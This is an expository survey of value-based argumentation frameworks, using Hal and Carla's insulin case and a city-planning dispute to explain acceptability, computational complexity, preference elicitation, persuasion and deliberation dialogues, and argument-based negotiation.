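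Nofal, Dunne and Atkinson prove in *Towards Average-Case Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation* that if no attack in a framework is between arguments with the same value, only unattacked arguments are objectively acceptable. If an argument has an attacker, a party that ranks the argument's own value first will accept it, because every attack on it fails. A party that ranks the attacker's value first will accept the attacker and reject the argument. So a mediator looking for common ground should try to answer each objection in terms of what the objector cares about. For example, offering to pay does this for somebody who cares about property, but repeating that a life was at stake does not.

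Parties usually want to agree on conclusions, and they can do so while accepting different arguments. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (2023) extends the labels to conclusions. A conclusion is an objective consequence of some arguments if it follows from them under every ranking of the values.

### Danger to Carla, and the place of facts

For somebody who wants to resist Christie and make Hal pay, an obvious reply to D is that poverty is no defence for theft, since we prosecute starving people who steal food. This argument, E, appeals to property and attacks D, and A attacks it. E doesn't change either party's view on compensation, because the life-first party disregards it and the property-first party already thought that Hal should pay. Its only effect is that the property-first party now rejects D, so the two parties have one fewer argument in common.

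A more serious objection, F, is that Hal put Carla's own life at risk by using her insulin. F is based on the value of life and attacks A. C attacks F on the ground that proper compensation would remove the danger. G, the claim that Carla had plenty of insulin, also attacks F. The table shows what each party accepts as the arguments are added.

| Arguments so far | Life first | Property first |
|---|---|---|
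| A to D | A, B, D | A, C, D |
| A to E | A, B, D | A, C, E |
| A to F | B, D, E, F | A, C, E |
| A to G | A, B, D, G | A, C, E, G |

Surprisingly, once F is added, the party that cares most about life rejects A, the argument that Hal may save his life, while the party that cares most about property still accepts it. F and A have the same value, so F's attack on A always succeeds unless F is itself defeated. The only argument that can defeat F is C, a property argument, and it does so only for a party that ranks property above life. With arguments A to F, the parties no longer agree on anything about Hal's right to the insulin.

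G restores the agreement as long as it defeats F for every party. It does, because every party must rank fact first. Without this rule, a party could rank life above fact and keep objecting that Hal had endangered Carla when he had not. The rule does not increase the number of rankings the agent has to check, because only life and property can change position.

The rule works less smoothly if the parties dispute the fact itself. Let H be the claim that Carla did not have plenty of insulin. G and H attack each other and both have the value "fact", so they form exactly the kind of cycle that no ranking can break. The property-first party isn't affected, because C answers F whether or not Carla had insulin to spare, and it still accepts A, C and E. For the life-first party, the procedure accepts B and D and then stops. This party will accept A if G is true, and E and F instead if H is true.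 (Bench-Capon's own list for the second case leaves out E, but with A gone nothing defeats it.)

Bench-Capon applies a strict standard to persuading someone while a fact is uncertain. The person being persuaded may believe whichever version suits them, so the persuader must show that the conclusion holds either way. A mediator can do better by finding out how much insulin Carla had. The computation shows that only the party that ranks life first needs to know this. Discussions of the case usually avoid the problem by stipulating that Hal checked before he took any.

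A year later, Dunne and Bench-Capon modelled the same case differently in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*. In this model, the argument that Hal would otherwise die directly attacks the argument about the danger to Carla, because his death is certain and hers is only possible. Both arguments have the value "life", and every party accepts the one for Hal, so the one about Carla is indefensible. Both models are reasonable readings of the case, but Hal's right to the insulin depends on Carla's supplies only in the earlier one.

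Objective acceptability is always relative to a set of arguments and attacks. A party that disagrees about which arguments attack which has not agreed to the result, however many value rankings the agent has tried. The agent should show the parties the attacks it relied on and ask whether they accept them before it announces common ground.

### The cost of checking every ranking

For a single ranking, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks. An agent that knows the parties' rankings can run the procedure once for each party. Checking all possible rankings takes much more computation because their number grows factorially with the number of values. Three values can be ranked in 6 ways, ten in 3,628,800, and fifteen in about 1.3 trillion.

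*Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. It concerns a city development project, with two arguments about sustainability (a and b), two about economics (c and d) and two about traffic (e and f). Argument b attacks a, a attacks d and e, c attacks d, d attacks b, and f attacks c. The six possible rankings of the three values produce only three different results.

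| Ranking | Accepted |
|---|---|
| sustainability, economics, traffic | b, c, e, f |
| economics, sustainability, traffic | b, c, e, f |
| economics, traffic, sustainability | b, c, e, f |
| sustainability, traffic, economics | b, d, e, f |
| traffic, sustainability, economics | b, d, e, f |
| traffic, economics, sustainability | a, d, e, f |

Nothing attacks f, so everybody accepts it. Everybody also accepts e, even though a attacks it, because only parties that put traffic first accept a, and for them the attack fails. Argument b is not objectively acceptable, but it is accepted under five of the six rankings. If no party holds the sixth, they can all agree on b as well, and they differ only about c and d.

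No fast method is likely to work for every framework. Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that deciding whether an argument survives under at least one ranking is NP-complete. An agent can quickly check a given ranking, but no known method always finds a suitable one quickly. Such a method would also solve many other hard search problems quickly. Deciding whether an argument survives under every ranking is coNP-complete. An agent can quickly check a ranking under which the argument fails, but showing that no such ranking exists may take a very long search.

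Their proof turns a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT into a dispute. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "x or y or not z", holds. Each variable gets two values of its own, one standing for true and one for false, and a ring of four arguments that alternate between them. The arguments with the higher-ranked value survive. Each clause becomes an argument that attacks a single target argument, and a surviving ring argument defeats the clause argument if it stands for a choice that satisfies the clause. The target survives only if every clause argument is defeated, so any ranking that lets it survive gives a solution to the puzzle.

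A mediator may also want to know which preference a disagreement depends on. Dunne and Bench-Capon call an ordered pair of values *critical* for an argument if the argument survives some ranking that puts the first value above the second, but no ranking that reverses them. Deciding whether a pair is critical is DP-complete, which means that it combines an NP question with a coNP question and is probably harder than either. They conclude that searching for critical pairs is unlikely to be worthwhile in general. With few values, though, a mediator can read them from a table. In the city example, a party accepts argument *a* only if it ranks traffic above economics and economics above sustainability.

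These worst-case results apply only when the agent has to consider every possible ranking. Dunne and Bench-Capon stress that a particular legal case or political decision involves few audiences, even if it involves many values. With three parties and fifteen values, the agent runs the procedure three times, rather than once for each of the 1.3 trillion possible rankings. It does have to learn the three parties' rankings, usually through a dialogue.

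### Faster methods

When the rankings of values are unknown, an agent can try them all, which is practical for more values than the factorial growth in rankings suggests. In experiments on random frameworks with at most 20 arguments, Nofal and colleagues found that this took about 2.4 seconds on average with eight values and about 46 seconds with nine, on the hardware they used for a 2012 paper. With more than nine values, an agent needs a faster method.

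One quick test can rule out objective acceptability. The agent takes each attacker of the argument in question, sets aside every argument that doesn't share that attacker's value, and runs the procedure on the rest. If the attacker survives, a party that ranks the attacker's value first will reject the argument. In Hal's case, for example, F survives among the life arguments, so A cannot be objectively acceptable until G is added. Dunne and Atkinson, who propose the test, also measured how often random frameworks with 100 to 400 arguments and 6 to 20 values contain at least one objectively acceptable argument. As they made attacks more likely, the share that did dropped from almost all to almost none over a narrow range of attack probabilities. They tried only a sample of the rankings for each framework, so they may have counted some arguments that an untested ranking would have ruled out.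 Real disputes are not random, but the result gives analysts a reason not to add doubtful attacks just to be thorough, since each one may remove a point of agreement.

Nofal and colleagues' own algorithm starts from the argument in question and works backwards through its attackers, their attackers, and so on. It stops following a line of attack when a value recurs after a different value. Suppose a property argument attacks a life argument, and another life argument attacks the property argument. If the party ranks life above property, the attack on the first life argument fails anyway. If it ranks property above life, the second life argument cannot defeat the property argument. The second life argument makes no difference to the first in either case. This is also why Christie could add D without endangering A.

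The algorithm then tries each value in first place and fills in more of the ranking only where the result is still unclear. For frameworks with nine values, it needed an average of 5.92 full or partial rankings, compared with 362,880 for the exhaustive search, and took about a tenth of a second. This average understates the work needed to confirm that everybody would accept an argument, which is what a mediator most wants to know. The algorithm saves most on subjectively acceptable arguments, because it can stop as soon as two rankings give different results. In larger tests, with 30 arguments and 15 values, the average rose to about 83 rankings, and in the worst case the algorithm is no better than the exhaustive search.

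Other methods exploit the structure of the dispute. Dunne draws a second graph, whose points are the values, with an arrow from one value to another if an argument with the first attacks an argument with the second. If this graph forms a tree, only the preferences between neighbouring values matter, so many rankings give the same result. With k values the agent has to consider at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ cases, or 512 for ten values. If the values form a single chain, ten values need at most 30 cases. (The theorem as printed would give 20, but its proof gives 30.) But Dunne also shows that the problem is NP-complete again for value graphs only slightly more tangled than trees.

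Kim and colleagues showed that the problem remains hard even if no value has more than two arguments and only one attack in the whole framework is between arguments with the same value. It becomes easy if, in addition to the two-argument limit, the arguments divide into two camps, with attacks only between them. Many two-sided disputes have such camps, but few meet the two-argument limit. Kim and colleagues also found a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the framework. It applies when the graph stays close to a tree after one adds a link between every two arguments that share a value.

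The method for frameworks with at most two arguments per value builds a ranking of values under which a given argument is accepted. In the city example, argument a has the same value as its attacker b, so the party cannot disregard the attack, and another argument has to defeat b. Only d attacks b, so the party must rank economics above sustainability. But c attacks d, again with the same value, and only f attacks c, so the party must also rank traffic above economics. Nothing attacks f, so the search ends. A mediator can use the resulting ranking to see exactly what priorities a party would need in order to accept a.

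For larger disputes with no helpful structure, an agent can use a SAT solver, a program that solves logic puzzles of the kind used in the hardness proof. Dunne's *Propositional Encodings of Value-based Argumentation Questions* shows how to translate the problem into this form. Each argument becomes a variable that is true if the party accepts it, and each ordered pair of values becomes a variable that is true if the party prefers the first to the second. The clauses require that the preferences form a proper ranking, that no accepted argument defeats another, and that the accepted arguments defend one another. A dispute with 50 arguments and 15 values needs 275 variables, plus one for each attack, which is small for a modern solver. One of the published clauses lacks a negation sign, so a developer should rederive it from the definitions.

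The same translation can test for objective acceptability. To test an argument x, the agent adds a copy, x′, with the same value and with x as its only attacker. The copy is accepted exactly when x is not. If the solver finds no ranking under which x′ is accepted, every possible party accepts x. If it finds one, a party with that ranking would reject x.

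## Learning and changing rankings through dialogue

An agent that knows nothing about how the parties rank their values can still report the arguments that survive under every ranking, but it needs at least part of each party's ranking to say anything about the other arguments. If asked to rank all the values, some parties may have no ranking to report. Searle argues that people usually arrive at their preferences by reasoning about what to do, rather than starting with them. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, accept this point and let rankings emerge while the parties discuss particular arguments. For example, a resident who has never compared traffic with sustainability may work out which matters more only when the council proposes a road.

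### Asking only what changes the outcome

In the city development project from the previous section, arguments a and b concern sustainability, c and d economics, and e and f traffic. There are six ways to rank the three values, but an agent needs at most two questions to learn which arguments a resident accepts. It first asks whether economics or traffic matters more. If the resident says economics, the agent can stop. If the resident says traffic, the agent also asks whether sustainability or economics matters more.

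| Resident's answers | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|
| economics above traffic | b, c, e, f |
| traffic above economics, sustainability above economics | b, d, e, f |
| traffic above economics, economics above sustainability | a, d, e, f |

The agent lists the rankings that fit the answers so far and computes the result for each. If the results differ, it asks about a pair of values whose order distinguishes them. When there are too many rankings to list, it can add the known preferences to the SAT encoding as clauses. It then uses the solver to look for one ranking under which the party accepts the disputed argument and another under which the party rejects it. If both exist, the agent asks about the pairs of values that they order differently.

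An agent can also tell from incomplete rankings that more questions are pointless. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne call two parties "at issue" over an argument if, given what the agent knows, one could still accept it and the other could not. Two residents who rank economics and traffic in opposite orders are at issue over c, wherever each places sustainability.

Short questionnaires are easy to manipulate, however. A resident who is asked only whether economics or traffic matters more can guess that the answer decides between c and d. If the resident wants c to win, they can answer "economics" whatever their real ranking is. The framework can't expose the lie, because every ranking is legitimate. The agent can mix in questions that don't affect the outcome, or hold the resident to the same answer in later disputes, but neither precaution will catch someone who lies consistently. It is safer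 to look first for conclusions that don't depend on the answer.

### Inferring a ranking from accepted arguments

Many people find it easier to judge an argument than to compare two abstract values. If a party says which arguments it accepts and which it rejects, the agent can work backwards to the ranking with two rules:

- If one accepted argument attacks another, the attack must have failed, so the party ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.
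- Every rejected argument must lose to an accepted one, so at least one accepted attacker must have a value that ranks as high as the rejected argument's value or higher.

Suppose a resident accepts b, d, e and f, and rejects a and c. Argument d attacks b, and the resident accepts both, so sustainability ranks above economics. The agent learns nothing from the rejection of a, because b attacks a and promotes the same value, so it would defeat a under any ranking. Only f attacks c, so the rejection of c shows that traffic ranks above economics. The agent still doesn't know whether the resident ranks sustainability above traffic, but both orders give the same accepted set.

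If the resident had accepted both a and b, no ranking would fit, because b attacks a and both serve sustainability. The agent should then check whether the resident disputes that b attacks a, or thinks that one of the arguments serves a different value.

The algorithm that Bench-Capon and colleagues published for this task misses the inference about traffic. When a rejected argument shares a value with an accepted one, the algorithm checks that no known preference blocks the attack on it, but does not record the preference that the attack needs. In the example it returns only "sustainability above economics". That also allows the ranking sustainability, economics, traffic, under which the resident would accept c instead of d. A developer can avoid the error by building the ranking from the top down. A value can go in next once two conditions hold:

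- Every value that has to rank above it is already in place.
- Each rejected argument with that value has an accepted attacker whose value is the same or already in place.

If values remain and none of them qualifies, no ranking fits. This method is still fast, but it needs a verdict on every argument.

Parties seldom give that many verdicts. Bench-Capon and colleagues therefore also designed a dialogue in which a party only sorts the arguments into those it wants to keep, those it wants to reject and those it doesn't mind about. A proponent defends the wanted arguments against an opponent, and first states any preferences needed to stop them from defeating one another. The opponent then raises objections, and the proponent tries four kinds of reply in this order:

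1. Add an optional argument that already defeats the objection, given the preferences stated so far.
2. State a preference that makes the objection fail.
3. Add an optional argument together with a preference that lets it defeat the objection.
4. Add an optional argument that conflicts with those already in use, together with enough preferences to cancel the conflicts.

The order keeps as many replies open as possible. An added argument may need defending, but a stated preference restricts every later reply. Bench-Capon and colleagues proved that if the proponent wins, the stated preferences support the wanted arguments, and that the proponent can win whenever some ranking supports those arguments. A poor choice may still force the proponent to go back and try another.

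They test the dialogue on Hal and Carla, this time with four values: Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's money and Carla's money. Suppose both have money, and Hal wants to take Carla's insulin without paying and have her buy the replacement. The opponent objects that Carla would have to spend her money. To defend this, Hal has to rank his life above Carla's money, which sounds reasonable, and his money above hers, which he might not have stated without being challenged.

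### Persuading a listener

In a persuasion dialogue, the listener's ranking of values determines which attacks succeed, so a speaker may have to use arguments they find weak themselves. Someone who supports a tax rise for the sake of equality might tell a business owner that the revenue would pay for training new staff. Bench-Capon considers this sincere as long as the speaker believes the conclusion for other reasons.

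*Agreeing to Differ* models persuasion as a game. A defender states a claim, and a challenger attacks it. They take turns attacking each other's latest argument, and the challenger can go back to try a different attack. Only the challenger may declare a preference between two values, which cancels the attacks that the preference overrides. Each declaration must be consistent with earlier ones. A challenger who runs out of moves must accept the claim.

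The defender can be sure of winning only if the claim is objectively acceptable. Otherwise the challenger can choose whatever preferences defeat it, and nothing in the game shows whether the challenger really holds them. The challenger has less freedom when it also has a claim to defend. In Hal's case with arguments A to F, F is the objection that taking the insulin endangered Carla. A challenger who insists that Hal must pay has to protect C, the argument about compensation, from the life argument D, which requires ranking property above life. But then C also defeats F, and the challenger has to accept A, that Hal was justified.

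Bench-Capon observes that debaters often get the listener to commit to a ranking on an uncontroversial issue and then show that it requires accepting something more debatable. This tactic is fair when the listener holds the preference in general. But people who form preferences by thinking about particular cases may answer an easy case without meaning to settle a harder one. An agent that has learned a ranking in one dispute should confirm it before relying on it in another, and should let the listener withdraw it.

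### How many questions a listener needs

*Efficiency in Persuasion Dialogues* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bench-Capon, 2012) is about finding the shortest conversation that lets a listener choose between two options. The listener has numerical weights that stay fixed throughout, instead of a ranking. In the example, Wilma recommends the Thai Palace to Bert, who is standing outside Burger World.

| Criterion | Bert's weight | Burger World | Thai Palace |
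|---|---|---|---|
| good quality | 6 | no | yes |
| cheap | 2 | yes | yes |
| licensed to sell alcohol | 2 | no | yes |
| close by | 1 | yes | no |

Bert should ask about the criterion with the most weight first and stop once one restaurant's lead exceeds the total weight of the criteria he has not checked. Quality puts the Thai Palace ahead by 6, and the weights of the other criteria add up to only 5, so one question is enough. If he starts with price and distance, as he does in the paper's sample conversation, he has to check three criteria.

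Atkinson and colleagues prove that this order minimises the expected number of criteria to check when each one is equally likely to be true or false of either option. They do this mainly by showing that replacing a lighter criterion with a heavier one never makes the questions asked so far less likely to settle the choice. They also claim that the order remains best when some criteria are more likely than others to hold, provided the listener's current favourite is at least as likely as its rival to meet each one. Their proof sketch doesn't support this, because the listener in it maximises the weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the probabilities, which can put a lighter criterion first.

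The result also applies to a ranking of values if each value's weight exceeds the sum of all the lighter ones. The highest-ranked value on which the options differ then determines the choice, so a listener should start with its most important value.

However, this order reveals the listener's priorities, which Atkinson and colleagues rely on. When Bert mentions a criterion, Wilma can infer that no more important one remains. They distinguish *open* persuasion, in which Wilma tells the whole truth, from *partial* persuasion, in which she says nothing false but may keep quiet about facts that hurt her case. If Burger World's food were also good, a partial persuader would not mention it. With a partial persuader, Bert should ask only about the Thai Palace and allow for the chance that Burger World is just as good. An agent acting for Bert would do better still to get the facts from somebody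 with no stake in the choice before revealing what he cares about most.

### Choosing arguments for another agent

*Choosing persuasive arguments for action* (Black and Atkinson, 2011) presents a system in which two agents with a shared goal have to agree on an action. Each agent has its own arguments and its own ranking. It also keeps a score between 0 and 1 for every value, which represents how strongly it believes that this value would win the other agent over. On its turn, an agent takes the first of these steps that it can:

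1. Agree to an action that the other agent has proposed, if it finds the action acceptable.
2. Propose an action that it finds acceptable, using the argument whose value has the highest score.
3. Object to a proposed action that it does not find acceptable.
4. Offer to close the dialogue.

The dialogue succeeds when both agents agree to the same action in consecutive turns, and fails when both offer to close it. Black and Atkinson also change the definition of defeat so that when two arguments attack each other, one defeats the other only if its value is ranked strictly higher. Two actions that serve the same value can therefore both remain acceptable.

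In one example, two agents are planning a Saturday together. The first ranks company highest, then distance, variety and money, and the second ranks them in the opposite order. The first agent suggests a restaurant for the company it offers, and the second objects that it is too far away. The first suggests a picnic because it would be nearby, and the second objects that it would offer no variety. The first then points out that a picnic is cheap, appealing to the value it ranks lowest itself, and the second agrees.

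After each failed proposal, the first agent lowers the score of the value it has just tried. The score drops by 0.1 if the agent has both further arguments for that value and objections it has not yet raised. It drops by 0.2 if only further arguments remain, by 0.4 if only objections remain, and to 0 if neither remains. In the printed example, the score for distance falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after the second proposal, although it should fall to 0 under the stated rule. The discrepancy doesn't affect the outcome. Black and Atkinson say that the sizes of the reductions need to be tuned by experiment.

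They prove that an agent with an accurate model can reach agreement under two conditions. It must know which value would win the other agent over if they pooled all their arguments, and at some point it must have an acceptable argument for an action that both would still accept after pooling. Their earlier analysis showed that this kind of dialogue always ends, and that it never ends without agreement if there is an action both agents find acceptable at that moment.

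Even so, the agents can agree on the wrong action. Two neighbours choosing between a hedge and a fence illustrate Black and Atkinson's counterexample. Ann ranks safety first, then privacy, cost and light. Ben ranks light first, then privacy, cost and safety. A hedge would give more privacy, and a fence would cost less. Only Ann knows the hedge would block the light, and only Ben knows its berries are poisonous. Neither thinks their objection outweighs privacy, so neither mentions it, and they agree on the hedge. If they had pooled what they knew, both would have rejected the hedge and accepted the fence.

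Neither neighbour lied, but each left out a fact that seemed unimportant to them and would have been decisive for the other. A mediating agent can prevent this by asking each party for every objection it knows, including those it considers trivial. The opposite failure can occur if neither agent starts with an action it finds acceptable. The dialogue may then end without agreement, even though pooling what the agents know would have revealed an acceptable action.

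Black and Atkinson assume that agents do not mislead each other. They point to research that uses game theory to identify when agents have no incentive to lie about arguments or hide them. A false ranking is harder to deal with than a false factual claim, because an agent can check a fact against the world but can check a preference only against the party's behaviour.

Black and Bentley (2011), in *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, simulated a simpler version of the system, without the scores. They generated random disputes with two to ten values and two to ten actions, gave each agent half of the arguments and a random ranking, and ran 1,000 disputes for each combination of settings, about 1.8 million in all. They scored an outcome 3 if both agents would accept it after pooling all the arguments, 2 if one would, 1 if neither would, and 0 if the agents reached no agreement.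 For every combination of settings, the dialogue did better than a method in which the agents only looked for an action that both already accepted.

This is good evidence that exchanging arguments helps honest agents, but the comparison somewhat favours the dialogue. When the simpler method found several actions, Black and Bentley gave it the score of the worst one. The method also had no access to the other agent's arguments, although the scoring depended on them. A stronger baseline would be an agent that collects all the arguments at the start, since it could always find an action that both agents accept after pooling their arguments, if one exists. Compared with that baseline, the dialogue would have the advantage of requiring the agents to disclose less.

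### Deliberating about a common ranking

Black and Atkinson call their system deliberation because the agents decide together what to do, though each agent judges by its own ranking throughout. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use the word in a more demanding sense, in which no party's ranking has authority over the others, so the parties look for a ranking they can all accept and then choose the action it supports. For example, Wilma's taste for cheap food is relevant if she and Bert are eating together, but not if she is advising him on where he should eat.

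According to their survey, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton published a set of speech acts for this kind of deliberation in 2013. Speech acts are the moves that participants make by saying something, such as proposing, asking and agreeing. A tool described in *Demonstrating the Distinctions Between Persuasion and Deliberation Dialogues* (Kirchev, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2019) uses them to generate both types of dialogue between agents. The two types have many moves in common, but an agent has to interpret them differently:

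| Move | In persuasion | In deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Propose an option | The listener compares it with its current favourite. | The group adds it to the options under discussion. |
| Ask whether an option has some feature | The listener reveals that the feature matters to it. | A party suggests that the feature should matter to the group. |
| State a preference between values | The listener's statement takes effect at once. | Any party's statement is a proposal, which the others can refuse. |
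| Agree to an option | The listener's agreement is enough. | Every party has to agree. |

Confusing the two can cause harm. For example, a tenant might tell a mediating agent that quiet matters more than cost. If the agent treats this as a listener's declaration, it will cancel the landlord's arguments about cost before the landlord can respond.

The parties do not need to agree on a complete ranking. In the city project, a group that agrees to put economics above traffic settles every argument and can leave sustainability unranked. The dialogue with wanted and rejected arguments can find such partial rankings. In the case where Hal and Carla both have money, Bench-Capon and colleagues combine Hal's wish to take the insulin with Carla's wish for compensation. Defending these wishes together requires only two preferences, Hal's life above Carla's money and Carla's life above Hal's money. A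 mediator could propose both preferences to them without asking whose life matters more.

The same dialogue can show that a disagreement about values is partly about facts. Bench-Capon and colleagues use it to compare Coleman's and Christie's views when Hal has no money. Coleman's view, that Hal should not take the insulin, leads to a position in which Carla's life ranks above Hal's money. Christie's view, that he should take it, leads to one in which Hal's life ranks above Carla's money. Bench-Capon and colleagues conclude that the two men differ over whose interests to favour, but anybody who ranks both lives above both people's money holds both preferences. The positions conflict because Coleman's is based on Carla having no money to replace the insulin, while Christie's is based on her having it. A mediator should find out which is true before telling the parties that their values clash.

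Deliberation can still fail if one resident insists on ranking economics above traffic and another insists on the reverse, because the agent cannot determine from the arguments in the framework which of them is right. The agent can then end the dialogue and report the two values in dispute, or invite the residents to give reasons for their rankings.

### Arguing about the ranking itself

An ordinary VAF cannot represent such reasons, because the ranking comes from outside the graph. Sanjay Modgil's extended argumentation frameworks, introduced in *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (2009), include the ranking in the graph. As Atkinson and Wyner explain, they allow an argument to attack an attack. An extended framework is a triple ⟨Args, R, D⟩, where Args is the set of arguments, R contains the attacks between arguments, and D contains pairs (X, (Y, Z)) in which argument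 X attacks Y's attack on Z. If one argument attacks Y's attack on Z and another attacks Z's attack on Y, these two arguments express opposite preferences, so they must also attack each other.

In the tax dispute, the equality argument and the enterprise argument attack each other. The reasons for preferring one value to the other now become arguments too:

- P: Equality matters more at present, because the gap between rich and poor has grown. P attacks the enterprise argument's attack on the equality argument.
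- Q: Enterprise matters more at present, because few people are starting businesses. Q attacks the equality argument's attack on the enterprise argument.

P and Q attack each other, so the tie remains, but it now concerns a question the parties can investigate. If new figures show that business start-ups are at a record high, an argument citing them defeats Q. P then survives and cancels the enterprise argument's attack, so the equality argument wins without either party having to declare a ranking at the start.

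Extended frameworks can also represent some disputes that a VAF cannot. One is the ring of three arguments in which a single attack fails only during routine planning. In an extended framework, the argument "this is routine planning" can attack that attack without attacking the others.

This flexibility can let a party apply its values inconsistently. In a VAF, a party that ranks property above life to escape one objection has to apply the same ranking everywhere. Bench-Capon and colleagues count this as an advantage over systems in which people prefer one argument to another, since those preferences don't carry over to other cases. An attack on a single attack doesn't carry over either, so a party could dismiss each inconvenient objection with a separate excuse. A designer can restore consistency by requiring each reason to concern a pair of values and applying it to every attack that involves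 the pair, except in stated circumstances.

A designer may not need special software to compute the results, because Modgil and Bench-Capon showed how to translate both extended frameworks and VAFs into an ordinary Dung framework whose arguments are about other arguments. But a single answer is no longer guaranteed, because reasons for opposite preferences can tie. Parties can also keep disputing the reasons for their reasons, so the agent needs a rule for when to stop.

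Changing a listener's ranking affects more than the argument at hand, and a persuader may have no reason to mention it. Suppose a developer, to win support for d, persuades a resident that traffic matters more than economics. If the resident ranks economics above sustainability, the change also makes the resident accept a and give up b, a consequence the developer never mentioned. Before recording a new ranking, the agent should show the resident every argument whose status would change.

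## Negotiating an agreement when the parties keep different rankings

Parties who refuse to change their rankings can still agree on what to do. In the quarrel over night-time building work, the resident and the builder can agree on a stopping time without settling whether sleep matters more than livelihood. An agent that negotiates between them has to know how much agreement it needs, because asking for more can start an unnecessary dispute.

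### Three kinds of agreement

Suppose a cyclist and a shopkeeper both end up supporting a lower speed limit in their street. They could have agreed in any of these ways:

- On a ranking: both now put safety above convenience, and the lower limit follows from that.
- On an action for shared reasons: both accept the argument that the limit would prevent accidents, though they still rank other values differently.
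- On an action for different reasons: the cyclist wants fewer accidents, and the shopkeeper thinks slower drivers will notice the shop.

Agreement on a ranking is the hardest to reach but the most useful afterwards, because the parties can apply the ranking to the next dispute about the street. Agreement for different reasons is usually easier to reach, but it covers only the current dispute. If a new bypass diverts the passing trade, the shopkeeper has no reason left to support the limit.

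Judges often agree on an outcome for different reasons, as when one writes a concurring opinion that accepts the majority's conclusion but not its reason. Zurek, Wyner and Bench-Capon (2024) point out that a concurring opinion need not attack the majority's argument, and that a later court can reuse the opinion. Similarly, in Hal's case, the life-first and property-first parties both accept that he was justified, but only one of them relies on compensation. An agent that records only the verdict loses the parties' reasons, which it would need if circumstances changed.

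### Offers without reasons

In most research on automated negotiation, agents don't give reasons for their offers. In alternating offers, the standard two-party procedure, one agent proposes a complete deal, and the agents then take turns either accepting the latest proposal or making another. Each agent has a private measure of how good every deal is and a reservation value, which is what it gets if there is no deal.

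Suppose the resident and the builder have four plans to choose from. Drilling can stop at eight or at ten, and lorries can unload on the main road or in the residents' lane. Unloading in the lane is faster, which makes up for a shorter working day, but it blocks the residents' parking. If the talks fail, both must wait for the council to rule.

| Plan | Drilling stops | Lorries unload | Resident's order | Builder's order |
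|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | at eight | on the main road | 1st | worse than waiting |
| B | at eight | in the lane | 2nd | 3rd |
| C | at ten | on the main road | worse than waiting | 2nd |
| D | at ten | in the lane | worse than waiting | 1st |

A simple strategy called MiCRO finds the one plan that both can accept. Each agent lists the plans from best to worst. An agent offers the next plan on its list only if the other side has made at least as many different offers as it has. Otherwise, it repeats an earlier offer. It accepts any offer at least as good as the next one it would make. Here the resident opens with A and the builder answers with D. The resident then offers B and the builder offers C. The resident has no other plan it can accept, so it repeats an earlier offer. The next plan on the builder's list is B, which the resident has already offered, so they agree on B.

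MiCRO needs only a ranking of the possible deals, so it suits people who cannot assign them numerical utilities. It doesn't model the other side, yet it outperformed leading entrants from a long-running international competition for negotiating agents. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) extends it to three or more parties. The extended agent concedes only as fast as the slowest of the others, because otherwise two flexible parties would keep giving ground to a stubborn third. It also counts accepting another party's offer as a concession, since the parties could otherwise get stuck repeating themselves. This version beat the competition's winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018. Anyone who claims that exchanging reasons improves a negotiation should have to show that it does better than this simple strategy.

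### What a reason can change

The procedure found plan B because the builder already knew that B was tolerable. Suppose the builder believes, wrongly, that the lane is too narrow for lorries. The builder then sees plan B as a shorter day with nothing in return, and would rather wait for the council. The two agents will repeat their offers until time runs out. The resident cannot tell from the offers what has gone wrong, though one sentence about the width of the lane would fix the problem.

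In argumentation-based negotiation, agents give reasons for their offers. A reason can change what the other side believes, as in the case of the lane, or change the options. If the resident explains that the drill is the problem and that plastering wakes nobody, the parties can schedule loud and quiet work separately. Suppose that with a single stopping time, every point one party gains is a point the other loses, and nine o'clock gives each of them 5 out of 10. If loud work stops at eight and quiet work continues until ten, the resident might get 8 and the builder 7. The product of their scores, which the Nash bargaining solution maximises, would then rise from 25 to 56.

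*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) formalizes this kind of change using a decision theory in which actions, circumstances and outcomes are all propositions. An agent can therefore divide a coarse option such as "work until ten" into finer ones and value each separately. When agents refine their options and values this way, a conflict that looked zero-sum can turn out to have gains for both sides.

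Finally, a reason can change how much weight a party gives an issue. A builder who hears that the resident works early shifts at a hospital may decide that sleep deserves more consideration. An agent's designer should be most careful about this kind of change, because a party with a moving story can use it to win concessions from a party without one.

### A protocol that combines offers and reasons

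Arguments alone work poorly for deals that cover several issues. There may be strong arguments for stopping early and equally strong ones for keeping lorries out of the lane, but these don't determine which an agent should concede to gain the other. In *Argument-based Multi-Issue Negotiation* (2025), one part of the agent therefore uses utilities to choose the offer, and another uses arguments to check and defend it.

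| Step | Offers alone | Offers with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an offer | Pick a deal that meets the agent's current target. | Do the same, then check that the agent's own beliefs support every part of the deal. |
| Send it | Send the deal. | Attach arguments that the other side is likely to accept. |
| Judge an offer | Compare it with the target. | Add any supporting arguments to one's own, compare the deal with the target, then check whether one's beliefs support it. |
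| Refuse it | Make a counteroffer. | Make a counteroffer, and explain the refusal if beliefs were the obstacle. |
| Learn from a refusal | Infer the other side's priorities from its offers. | Do the same, and reconsider deals that had lacked support. |

The target falls as time passes. Among the deals that meet it, the agent chooses the one it thinks the other side will like best. To estimate this, it assumes that people concede first on what matters least to them, so it treats an issue on which the other side rarely concedes as important. If the builder changes the unloading place in every offer but never the finishing time, the resident's agent concludes that the builder cares about the time.

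Here, reasons can change an agent's beliefs, and so lead it to reconsider a deal it had ruled out, but they never change utilities or the weights of issues. An agent that refuses an offer because it is worth too little gives no explanation. This protects each party from being persuaded to change its priorities, but it also means the parties never discover that loud and quiet work could be separated.

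In 200 simulated negotiations, the protocol reached agreement in 67 per cent of those with two issues and 64 per cent of those with three. A standard agent that exchanged only offers reached agreement in 94 and 100 per cent, respectively. But only 40 and 29 per cent of its negotiations ended in deals consistent with both agents' beliefs, which could represent ethical principles or laws as well as facts.

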